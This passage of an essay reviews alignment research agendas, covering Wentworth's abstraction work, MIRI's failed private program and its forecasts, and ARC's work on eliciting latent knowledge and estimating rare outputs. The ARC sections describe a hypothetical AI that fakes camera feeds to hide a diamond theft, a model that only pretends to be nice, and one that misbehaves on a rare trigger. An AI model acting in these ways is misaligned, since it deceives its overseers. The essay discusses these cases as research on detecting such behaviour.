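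This seems sound as advice on choosing research problems, but it is less useful for judging the research afterwards, because a project that would have continued under any target can't lose support when a target fails. The claim that abstraction is a bottleneck therefore needs a separate test, such as whether anyone makes progress on the blocked problems without a theory of abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner compared abstraction to measure theory, which supplies the foundations of probability but isn't needed for a great deal of useful work in it. They also thought that ordinary interpretability experiments were already revealing whether different networks learn the same concepts, the question Wentworth's theory was meant to make testable. Wentworth replied that people need to spend a long time trying and failing to solve the foundational problems before they see why a theory of abstraction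 is needed. He may be right, but his answer gives a funder or a student no way to check.

Several readers of the 2025 post doubted that solving abstraction would give the plan what it needs. One argued that concepts such as love and humor depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might share our concept of a tree and still lack the concepts that matter most. Another objected to the final step, arguing that values are spread messily through a mind and that rewriting them may be about as hard as building a new mind. A third pointed out that people can plan quite well for goals they don't hold by imagining that they hold them, which suggests that planning is separable from values and that someone could redirect it. The second reader accepted this for ten minutes of planning but not for fifty years, arguing that a person edited to work on one mathematical problem for life would eventually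 wonder why, and that you couldn't remove the habit of asking such questions without damaging the ability to solve the problem. Retargeting the search requires planning to stay redirected over the longer period. If that is impossible, a complete theory of abstraction would still help interpretability, but the plan as Wentworth now describes it would fail.

Another objection is that some of what Wentworth studies may come from human limits rather than from the world. He asks why nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to flowcharts, consists of boxes joined by lines, and suspects that natural abstraction explains it. A reader's simpler explanation is that people can't follow anything more complicated. For example, methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C because of a vast number of small interactions between molecules. Nobody draws a diagram of those interactions because no human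 could read it, though a superintelligence might find it perfectly natural.

Wentworth gave his strongest reply when a reader of the 2024 post worried that theory developed elsewhere might never transfer to deep learning. He said he worried more that findings about today's networks won't matter for tomorrow's. A theory of abstraction should outlast any particular kind of AI. This argument was stronger when he thought AGI was 10 to 15 years and at least one breakthrough away. If the dangerous models are descended from current ones, as METR's results make more likely, then generality matters less and speed matters more. He could make this defense testable without giving up generality, for instance by naming a date by which researchers using natural latents will find a concept in a real network that existing interpretability methods have missed.

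## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report that its program had largely failed

Wentworth published odds and dates for his plan and has graded some of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published neither for the research program it started in 2017. Yet in December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the program had "largely failed". MIRI had kept most of the work confidential, so outsiders don't know what would have counted as success.

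Nobody can score what MIRI said in advance about that program, but its staff also published 20 numerical forecasts of progress in their public research, along with yearly forecasts of spending. These give some idea of how well the staff predicted and how they reported a miss.

### A replacement for gradient descent

MIRI's first research agenda, from 2014, dealt with abstract puzzles about ideal reasoners. By early 2017 its senior staff thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had assumed, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any major new idea. They decided to explore some new directions alongside the old ones. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they planned to keep the new work private at least through late 2017 and to decide in the fall how much more of it to do and whether to make any of it public.

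In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would now keep most new results internal unless staff specifically decided to release them, and he described the new research directions only in outline. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces its errors. Nobody designs the resulting network, and people struggle to understand it. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose workings people could follow from the start. Its researchers also hoped to work out which parts of thinking could be made transparent, and to test some deeper alignment problems in software.

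Soares measured progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He was hopelessly confused about infinity at ten but not at 20, because by then he could learn concepts that mathematicians had worked out long before. He hoped MIRI could do the same for questions such as what it means to aim an AI at a goal. He conceded that for now people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

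MIRI chose secrecy partly because a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's results would resemble interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error in a calculation without making computers faster, or probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, where they didn't have to worry about the consequences of each idea. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback from outside and more difficulty for donors in judging the work, but thought the policy would speed up the research overall.

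### What MIRI said in advance

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) asked donors to help it expand into the new directions. The appeal contained targets for hiring and spending but no odds, dates or milestones for the research. In a footnote, MIRI warned that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

A year later Soares was more hopeful, though no more specific. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion before anyone built AGI. He wrote that none of his colleagues expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem. He also wrote that the staff had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but MIRI didn't publish these milestones.

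The nearest thing to a failed forecast came in MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2019). Soares wrote that he was disappointed by the slow progress and had expected exciting results sooner. He now expected them "reasonably soon", mostly because he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of ordering, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Within a year he had given up on the program as his main effort. "Reasonably soon" is too vague to score, but an ordinary reader would call this a miss. It is also a reason to distrust a feeling of steady progress as a sign that a program will soon produce results.

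Some people remember MIRI as having claimed a "medium" probability of success. The phrase came up in October 2016, before the new program existed, when MIRI (2016) answered questions from the public and someone who recalled asking about it two years earlier wanted the current estimate. Soares thought the phrase came from old arguments about whether to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs, where "medium" meant something like 1% or 10%, as opposed to the odds of winning a lottery. He said that MIRI's chance of making the first AGI designs easy to align wasn't "stellar", but that he was comfortable calling it higher than 1%. This estimate is almost useless for grading because it covers both 2% and 60%, and it wasn't about the 2017 directions.

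In the same session, Soares recalled that in 2015 he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, soon developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares counted this as serious progress on two of the five problems, maybe three. This is the closest thing to a successful forecast in MIRI's research record, though Soares had said only that he would be thrilled by such progress, not that he expected it.

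In the other answer, a MIRI staff member gave a stopping rule. Asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI, they replied that they would probably do something else if three things were all true: steering academia and industry looked too difficult, MIRI's own research wasn't moving fast enough, and transformative AI seemed close enough. This was one person's view and included no numbers, but Soares gave much the same reason when he gave up on the program four years later.

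### The December 2020 statement

In MIRI's yearly strategy update (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, an attempt to find foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep putting their main efforts there. The work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He didn't know whether the staff had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong.

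According to the update, some researchers were leaving, some would try to rescue the work, and others were moving on to different experiments. Soares still had some hope for the theory. He and his colleagues were "regrouping". They listed a few possibilities, such as housing several unrelated approaches or committing to a new one, but did not choose one.

MIRI had never published a success condition, so its report reflected how much hope two people had. Their view is still useful because they knew the work better than anyone. But we can't judge their forecasts from it, since "largely failed" would be accurate whether Soares had privately given the program a 10% or an 80% chance of success.

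The statement is also unclear about how much had failed. Soares referred specifically to the search for new foundations. MIRI described its senior staff as more pessimistic about the 2017 directions in general, but didn't report separately on the work on transparent thinking or the software experiments. Those may have failed too, or they may have produced something that MIRI still considers too risky to publish. MIRI put it more gently in that month's newsletter, telling subscribers that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling the work back.

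### Forecasts of public research

MIRI's forecasts for its public research were much more specific. Between 2015 and 2018, Soares and later Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and then scored the actual progress. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) includes the results for the first three years. Of 15 predictions, eight were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high.

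The following year went worse. Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 were too high in three of the five areas and too low in none. The largest miss was in embedded world-models, the study of how a reasoner can model a world it is part of. He had predicted a 3 and gave it a 1.

Over all four years, the predictions were off by a total of 18 points. Always guessing 3, the middle of the scale, would have given a total error of 24 points, and always guessing 2 would have given 20. The researchers therefore did only slightly better than the best constant guess, though nobody could have known in advance that it was 2. The comparison is rough because the steps on the scale aren't equal. MIRI warned that three "limited" results don't add up to one "modest" result. The researchers also graded their own work, with no outside judge.

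MIRI pointed out that merging some of its research areas had made its forecasts look better than they had been, and it printed the scores under the old headings as well. In 2016 it had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can reason about a smarter successor, but scored the result a 4. It had predicted a 3 for error tolerance and scored the result a 1. When Garrabrant later merged these two areas with a third, the errors partly canceled out, leaving a prediction of 3 and a result of 4.

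MIRI stopped making these predictions after 2018. In *2018 in review* (2019), staff explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores were a poor measure of overall progress, and that it was too hard to predict what they would disclose in 2019. Part of the 2018 shortfall may therefore have come from underestimating how much research would stay private, and the research itself may have gone better than the scores suggest. But the policy of keeping research private also ended MIRI's only regular numerical forecast of its research, at the start of the year in which the private program began to disappoint its leaders.

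### Forecasts of spending

MIRI forecast its budget with a point estimate, usually inside a range, and then published what it had spent.

| Year | Forecast | Spent | Difference from point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83M | $1.73M | 5% under |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5M, point estimate $2.25M | About $2.1M | 7% under |
| 2018 | $2.8M | Just over $3.75M | 34% over |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5M, point estimate $4.8M | About $6M | 25% over |
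| 2020 | $6.4–7.4M, point estimate $6.8M | Slightly above $7.4M | 9% over |

The last two amounts are MIRI's estimates, each made in December of the year it covers. The forecasts weren't especially accurate. Spending was at the bottom of one range and above the top of the other two. Nobody can check whether the ranges were well calibrated, because MIRI didn't say how likely it thought spending was to fall inside them.

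MIRI compared its spending with its forecasts and explained the larger gaps. It spent more than planned in 2018 because donors had given more than it expected, and it used the money for recruiting, higher salaries and a new office. It blamed most of the 2020 overrun on the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. For the 2019 forecast, which had the most careful method, MIRI (2018) combined estimated ranges for each major kind of spending and found that nearly all the uncertainty came from how many researchers it would hire. That forecast left out one-off costs such as new offices, so comparing it with total spending may be slightly unfair.

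MIRI nevertheless acknowledged that the 2019 figure fell outside its range, but said it was in line with the higher end of estimates it had revised internally early that year. As with Wentworth's eight-year estimate, no outsider had seen the revised estimates at the time.

MIRI treated its other organizational targets the same way. In December 2017 it aimed to hire around ten research staff in two years. By May 2019 it thought six to eight was most likely. That December it reported eight hires, with a ninth due to start in February, and expected to hire about ten more by the end of 2021, but a year later researchers were leaving. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that MIRI's campaign to raise $1 million had brought in $601,120.

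A budget is much easier to forecast than a theory, because MIRI controlled most of its spending and spending can be measured unambiguously. But the budget figures do rule out the explanation that MIRI published no odds for its research because its staff didn't know how to publish an uncertain forecast or disliked admitting that one had been wrong.

### Agent foundations

The December 2020 statement covered the research directions MIRI began in 2017, not its older work on agent foundations, so MIRI did not declare all its research a failure that year. Soares and Yudkowsky had been the most enthusiastic about the 2017 directions, while other researchers had continued the original agenda, much of it in public, under the heading of embedded agency. The term refers to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, is smaller than that world, and may have to reason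 about copies or changed versions of itself. Textbook theories of decision-making usually treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game.

MIRI picked out two new frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020. The first was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do and each cell is the resulting world. The same situation can be divided into agent and environment in many ways, which give different tables, and the theory describes how those tables are related. The second was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with a reasoner that may not have thought of the true explanation for what it observes. Such a reasoner considers a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and prepares for the worst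 case in the set.

Researchers in this part of MIRI could change direction openly. Abram Demski, for example, substantially changed his mind around December 2018 about treating learning and decision-making as separate problems. He moved toward theories of learning and wrote up his reasons, so anyone who disagreed could answer him.

MIRI did not always publish work when it said it would. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had solved the original version of a problem about how an agent can trust its successors, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in May 2019, but did not mention it in either of its next two year-end reports. This was a minor lapse, given how little he had promised. Another paper that MIRI announced at the same time, on AI systems that develop goals of their own during training, came out in 2019 and drew a great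 deal of discussion.

MIRI continued to fund agent foundations on a smaller scale after 2020. The work was still going on in 2023, and at least one team from 2017 was still active. In 2024 the agent foundations team left MIRI, and its members continued to pursue the same goal independently. MIRI had changed its goal and priorities by then, but it didn't say that the theory had been refuted or that the team had missed a target.

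Opinion inside MIRI has stayed favorable. When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations, an outsider asked which of its past projects had been successes and which had been justifiable failures. An employee, speaking personally, called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That shows the work was influential, but not that it made any AI system easier to align. MIRI had always described these theories as a way of becoming less confused, with no immediate use.

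### From regrouping to policy

MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan but didn't find one they wanted to make the organization's main focus. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Some research continued under Soares. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes one later project, in which the group talked with Soares for four hours a day during about one week in six. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have given better feedback, but Soares said it would be more of a burden for him. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa asked for some outside the main direction and spent a few months on two of them without much progress. This is one person's account of one project, but it suggests that MIRI's researchers still had difficulty knowing whether their work was going well after the 2017 program ended.

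In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. MIRI said it made the change because its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than its leaders had expected. For example, the majority leader opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

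Technical alignment has been a small part of MIRI's work since then. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was hiring for communications and for a technical governance team, which studies questions such as how governments could verify compliance with an agreement to halt. The employee who answered questions in late 2025 named that team's work and a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the main examples of what donors had recently funded.

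The three questions for judging a change of direction have mixed answers for these changes. MIRI stated the miss very clearly in 2020. New evidence also seems to have prompted the change, but only MIRI could see the most important part of it, the slow progress of private research. MIRI made no new prediction because it had no new aim yet. It would be harsh to count this heavily against Soares, since admitting that he had no plan was more honest than inventing one.

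The 2024 change does better on the second question, because anyone could see the release of much stronger AI models and how politicians reacted. It does only partly well on the third, because MIRI gave no date or numerical odds for an agreement. It said only that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", though more likely to than anything else it knew of. But everyone will be able to see whether governments sign such an agreement, while nobody outside MIRI could have seen whether its researchers had found new foundations for optimization.

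### How much the admission is worth

A sympathetic reader could take the 2020 statement as a model of candor. About three years after announcing an approach based largely on their own ideas, MIRI's leaders admitted that it had not worked, adding a large and unflattering entry to the kind of public record that Lakatos wanted. MIRI had published no odds to be held to, and its leaders could have kept reporting steady but slower progress than they would like, as they had for two years, without giving many outsiders grounds to object.

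A skeptic would reply that MIRI reported the failure without publishing a record of what it tried. Soares named three possible causes, and whether someone else should try again depends on which is correct. Another attempt makes sense if his staff carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. A researcher who wants to replace gradient descent today would learn from the statement that some capable people tried and gave up, but not which mistakes to avoid.

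Secrecy may even have contributed to the failure. Chan, Lang and Jenner could check Wentworth's theorems because he had published his proof sketches. Nobody outside MIRI had the same chance to find errors in the 2017 program while there was still time to fix them. Soares had expected secrecy to speed up the research despite this drawback, but the program failed partly because it was too slow. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, so this doesn't prove him wrong, but MIRI's stated reason for secrecy needs more support now than it did in 2018.

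The same employee said in 2025 that people at MIRI seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they tell one another the percentage chance that something will work out. The employee also said that a big research push, dated to 2020 and 2021 but probably the same program or its last phase, had been the right bet even though it produced "(essentially) nothing". Both claims could be true, since most long shots fail. But readers have no list of the projects, percentages or outcomes, and people easily remember their own forecasts as better than they were.

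The statement is good evidence that MIRI's leaders were willing to admit failure, but almost no evidence about whether they could forecast their own research. They could have provided evidence of that without revealing any technical ideas. In 2018, for example, they could have published a forecast giving a 40% chance that Soares and Yudkowsky would still be putting their main efforts into the new directions at the end of 2020. This would have revealed only how confident they were, and Soares was already telling readers how excited he was. Readers could have graded the forecast using Soares and Yudkowsky's own account, which they gave on schedule.

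## The Alignment Research Center's changing goals and its ten percent estimate

ARC has changed its main research goal about three times since 2021, but it has never announced that it was giving up on its program, as MIRI did in a single announcement. Each time, ARC kept the old goal as a later step in a longer plan, so it never had to call a goal missed. It also had no standard for judging whether its methods were good enough until 2025. Its methods now meet that standard for some networks with random weights, but not yet for trained ones.

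In 2026, after this last change, Christiano estimated that ARC had about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. He included with it a shorter-term forecast that resolves by about August 2027.

### From a diamond in a vault to heuristic arguments

ARC's first public goal, set out in a December 2021 report, was to solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through cameras. A capable AI could let the diamond be taken and tamper with the cameras so that they still show it. The AI's internal calculations would represent the fact that the diamond is gone, and a solution to ELK would make the AI report that fact. ARC wanted a solution that works in the worst case, including when the AI is trying to hide the truth.

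In 2022 ARC took up a more mathematical goal when Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu began trying to formalize heuristic arguments, which give good reason to believe a mathematical claim without proving it. For example, mathematicians believe there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, though nobody has proved it. They believe this because there would be infinitely many such pairs if primes were scattered at random with their known density. ARC hoped to write arguments like this in a formal language and apply them to neural networks, which are also mathematical objects. The explanation of a network might be as large as the network itself and impossible for a person to read, but an algorithm could use it.

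The purpose was still to solve ELK. If an algorithm had an explanation of why the cameras usually show the diamond, it could check whether the same explanation holds today, and raise an alarm if the cameras show the diamond for some new reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The explanations might also allow low-probability estimation, or estimating how often a model will do something terrible when the event is too rare to turn up in tests. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, described these in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) as the two tasks ARC had set itself to make its idea of an explanation concrete.

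By then ARC had made the general language for heuristic arguments a lower priority, though Matolcsi wrote that ARC had not given it up. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* had followed the 2022 work and dealt with how estimates based on such arguments should behave. ARC now mostly calls these estimates "mechanistic" instead of "heuristic". The new term did not turn any failed forecast into a success, although the change looks like reframing. In an appendix to the 2022 work, Christiano, Neyman and Xu had described the algorithm behind ARC's best result of 2026.

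Work on anomaly detection has gone worse. Matolcsi worried mainly about false alarms. For example, a robber might send a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and the AI might save the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond would be safe, but not for the usual reason. ARC's staff agreed that their method would flag cases like this one, though they expected fewer of them than Matolcsi did.

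They had a partial answer, which was that half-finished tampering looks odd. If you delete half the actions of an honest AI guarding the diamond, the robber may get it, but the cameras will still agree with one another, whereas if you delete half the actions of an AI that is faking the pictures, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw no clear connection to the rest of the agenda. The approach also fails if the robber is attacking the cameras, because an honest AI that defends only half of them leaves the same mismatch. ARC accepted that objection and had no solution. Matolcsi thought the bigger problem was that nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

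ARC researcher Mike Winer confirmed this a year later. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), he listed anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of the plan and wrote that it was "mostly on the back burner". He couldn't begin to say how it would work, and had the impression that none of his colleagues could either, though many still thought it possible. He was speaking only for himself, but he was as frank as Soares was in 2020, though he was admitting a delay rather than reporting a failure. ELK is in a similar position. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described the problem of pointing to something like a real diamond, rather than a picture of one, as a later stage of the project for which he had some ideas but "far from a complete story".

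### A test that ARC's method lost

Low-probability estimation was easier to test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed three small language models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Wu and Hilton picked tokens whose true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would rarely produce the token even once.

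The method that came from ARC's agenda recorded the model's internal state just before each output, split it into two uncorrelated parts, and treated the parts as fully independent. If they are independent, any first part can be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The main alternative was importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects for the bias this search introduces. Both versions of importance sampling beat ARC's method, which beat plain sampling.

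Wu and Hilton reported this in their abstract but still saw reason to continue. Importance sampling has to find an input that causes the rare event, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. An AI that is hiding its intentions might be more like the hash function than like the small models in the experiment. Also, training a model against importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for bad cases and train on them, so a method that needs no examples would offer something new.

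Matolcsi liked the paper, but wrote in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that it "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods". He told a reader that the experiments were inconclusive because they were only the first, but that nobody should count them in the agenda's favor. This seems right, since ARC chose the task and a standard technique did it better. The hash example shows that ARC's approach could do better on some problems, but it is a thought experiment, while the paper's experiments used real language models. The paper contains no advance prediction that ARC's method would do better, so the result is evidence about the method and not about anyone's forecasting.

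Other work on the task has continued. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. It also proposes a new family of scoring rules, because an underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate wastes an auditor's time. ARC itself moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, according to a summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton.

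### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a more specific goal. It wanted to estimate a network's behavior by reasoning from its structure, and to do so at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computing.

The post uses the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold to show why structure helps. Suppose the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million. All three then hold for one input in 10¹⁸, so you would need roughly 10¹⁸ random inputs to expect to see a single case. But if you knew from the detector's internals that it checks three independent conditions, you could estimate each condition's probability separately from about a million inputs and multiply the results, using about 3 million inputs in total.

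The saving depends on the properties being independent. Matolcsi gave a similar example in which a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they coincide in 2 of every 10,000, a rate 25 million times as high. People's habits determine which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody can infer those habits from the model's weights unless the model has learned them.

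ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. Averaging the results of N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. The principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's weights an explanation, such that the following are true:

- Cost: the estimator takes no longer than running the network N times, up to a constant factor.
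- Accuracy: its expected squared error is at most V/N, for any N.
- Size: the explanation is no longer than the list of weights, again up to a constant factor.
- Method: the estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure of the network.

Without a further requirement, an explanation could succeed just by containing the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly drawn questions, so memorizing one number doesn't help.

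The principle is only that an explanation exists, which is little use if nobody can find it. ARC has a stronger version, called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation alongside it, using about as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the cost of training would be a lot to ask of an AI company, but ARC considers the expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

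ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the post gives an example. Suppose there is a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Anyone using sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its answer for those 100 inputs and goes on assuming 0 for all the others until someone supplies a reason for the pattern. A deceptive model is dangerous because people assume that it will behave in new situations as it did in tests, so there is a reason to avoid extrapolating this way, even if it seems perverse.

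The argument for the principle is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. If an estimator does worse than sampling, it must be missing some structure that a better explanation would include. The conclusion is much bolder than this argument suggests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the principle would mean someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing a single game between them.

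ARC acknowledged that this is a change of goal. It conceded in the post that before 2025 it had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". That is a serious admission for an organization then in its fourth year, and it means outsiders can't fairly mark the earlier goals as hits or misses. The new goal also does well on the most demanding of the three questions about changes of direction, because it comes with predictions that can be proved wrong. Anyone can run ARC's algorithm and random sampling on the same network and see which gives the more accurate estimate.

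### What ARC has solved so far

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, the simplest standard kind of neural network, with random weights like those a network has before training. Their algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without ever running the network. The description consists of cumulants, which include means, variances, correlations, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping more terms takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, gives a more accurate answer. With terms up to the third order, doubling the network's width cuts the squared error about eightfold.

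For networks of fixed depth, they proved that at high accuracy the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments at width 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,700 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events 100 times too rare for that many samples to detect.

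These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize it for real hardware. But the experiments do show that the theory was useful. Two of the algorithm's less obvious features came directly from the mathematical analysis of its errors, and when Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

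The table shows how ARC described each case in 2025 and what it had reported by late 2026.

| Case | In 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of random half-spaces | Solved | Roughly matches or beats sampling |
| Number of solutions to a random logic formula | Solved | Roughly matches or beats sampling |
| Permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s | Solved | Called trivial |
| Permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s | Not listed | Further behind sampling |
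| Wide random networks of fixed depth | Algorithm and proof sketch | Beats sampling, with a proof |
| Very deep or narrow random networks | Open | Open |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | "Substantial progress" | No solution reported; trained networks listed as a key challenge |
| AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained networks | Not listed | Not yet explained |

In 2025 ARC hoped to publish its results "in the coming months". The result on wide networks appeared in May 2026 and was stronger than promised, since ARC had spoken only of competing with sampling in its 2025 post. This is one of the few clearly successful forecasts by any theorist in the field, though it was an easy one, because ARC already had a working algorithm and a sketch of the proof. ARC released the half-space and logic results as internal notes, and said in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*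 (2026) that it might not get around to a full paper for some time.

That post also shows that one of the successes on the 2025 list was much easier than readers of the list could have known. The permanent of a matrix is a sum with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. If the entries are randomly 1 or −1, the terms are uncorrelated and almost entirely cancel, so guessing an average of zero is already more accurate than using any practical number of samples. The real problem is the version with 0s and 1s, and ARC said plainly that it was further behind there.

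The more important gap is between random networks and trained ones. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC compared its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if ARC could also update its estimate after each training step, it could follow the network through to the end of training. ARC expects this "inductive step" to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order terms very important, and the algorithm ignores most high-order terms. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

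Winer was blunter about this part of the agenda, writing that ARC didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has started a public contest with the competition site AIcrowd to improve its estimators for random networks. The contest gives outsiders an incentive to challenge ARC's claims, but it tests the part of the agenda that was already going well.

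### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

While at ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write up its plans for the public. He kept putting it off because he could never describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. After leaving, he published three posts on why he doubted the agenda would work, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He warned that he had probably misrepresented some of the agenda. ARC had supported the project, and in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* it recommended the posts to its readers.

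His central objection was about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed it in the training text, and the deeper reasons lie in American history. Anyone explaining the model has to accept such facts as given. But if they can also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, their explanation is useless for catching a model that only pretends to be nice. Nobody at ARC could tell him how to decide which facts to accept.

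ARC hoped to avoid drawing one by giving the search for explanations a limited budget and rewarding it for explaining what matters. Matolcsi didn't see how the reward could work. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not Newton's law of gravitation, which explains both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering that law and never get to the model's plans.

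He also doubted that any estimate could catch an AI that waits for a sufficiently unusual signal before misbehaving. Christiano's own example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number, factors that nobody can yet compute. The correct factors would be astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs, so training the model to lower the estimate would hardly affect its plan to misbehave. ARC agreed that it would need a more sophisticated method for this case.

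Matolcsi compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. He put the chance of the full agenda working at about 0%, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He admitted his figure might sound overconfident, and added that any higher number would have obliged him to stay, given the stakes, which is a poor reason for choosing a probability. In his first post he wrote that he was very skeptical by the time he left, but he later said in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that this was "not quite true", because his doubts had started earlier, and that he was ashamed of having stayed so long.

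One staff member replied that the best case for ARC didn't depend on the full plan. They said a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that anomaly detection and low-probability estimation were mainly ways of testing it. "Useful for something" is a loose standard, but Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal required a solution to the problem of unexplainable facts. After thinking it over and consulting others, the staff member conceded that he was basically right and said they now thought ARC should work on both problems in parallel "to some extent".

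ARC seems to have done little of this. Winer wrote in 2026 that it had spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data, where the problem arises. But he thought the problem had recently become a series of bounded technical questions, whereas ARC had not known how to approach it before.

In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano, wrote a longer reply. He said ARC had dropped the assumption behind Matolcsi's central objection. In 2025, ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about outside data can be taken as given. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than by playing out games. He also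 thought ARC no longer needed to divide a limited budget among the things it wanted to explain. It would learn one explanation of the whole network during training, and handle the remaining unstructured detail by using more computation on each question.

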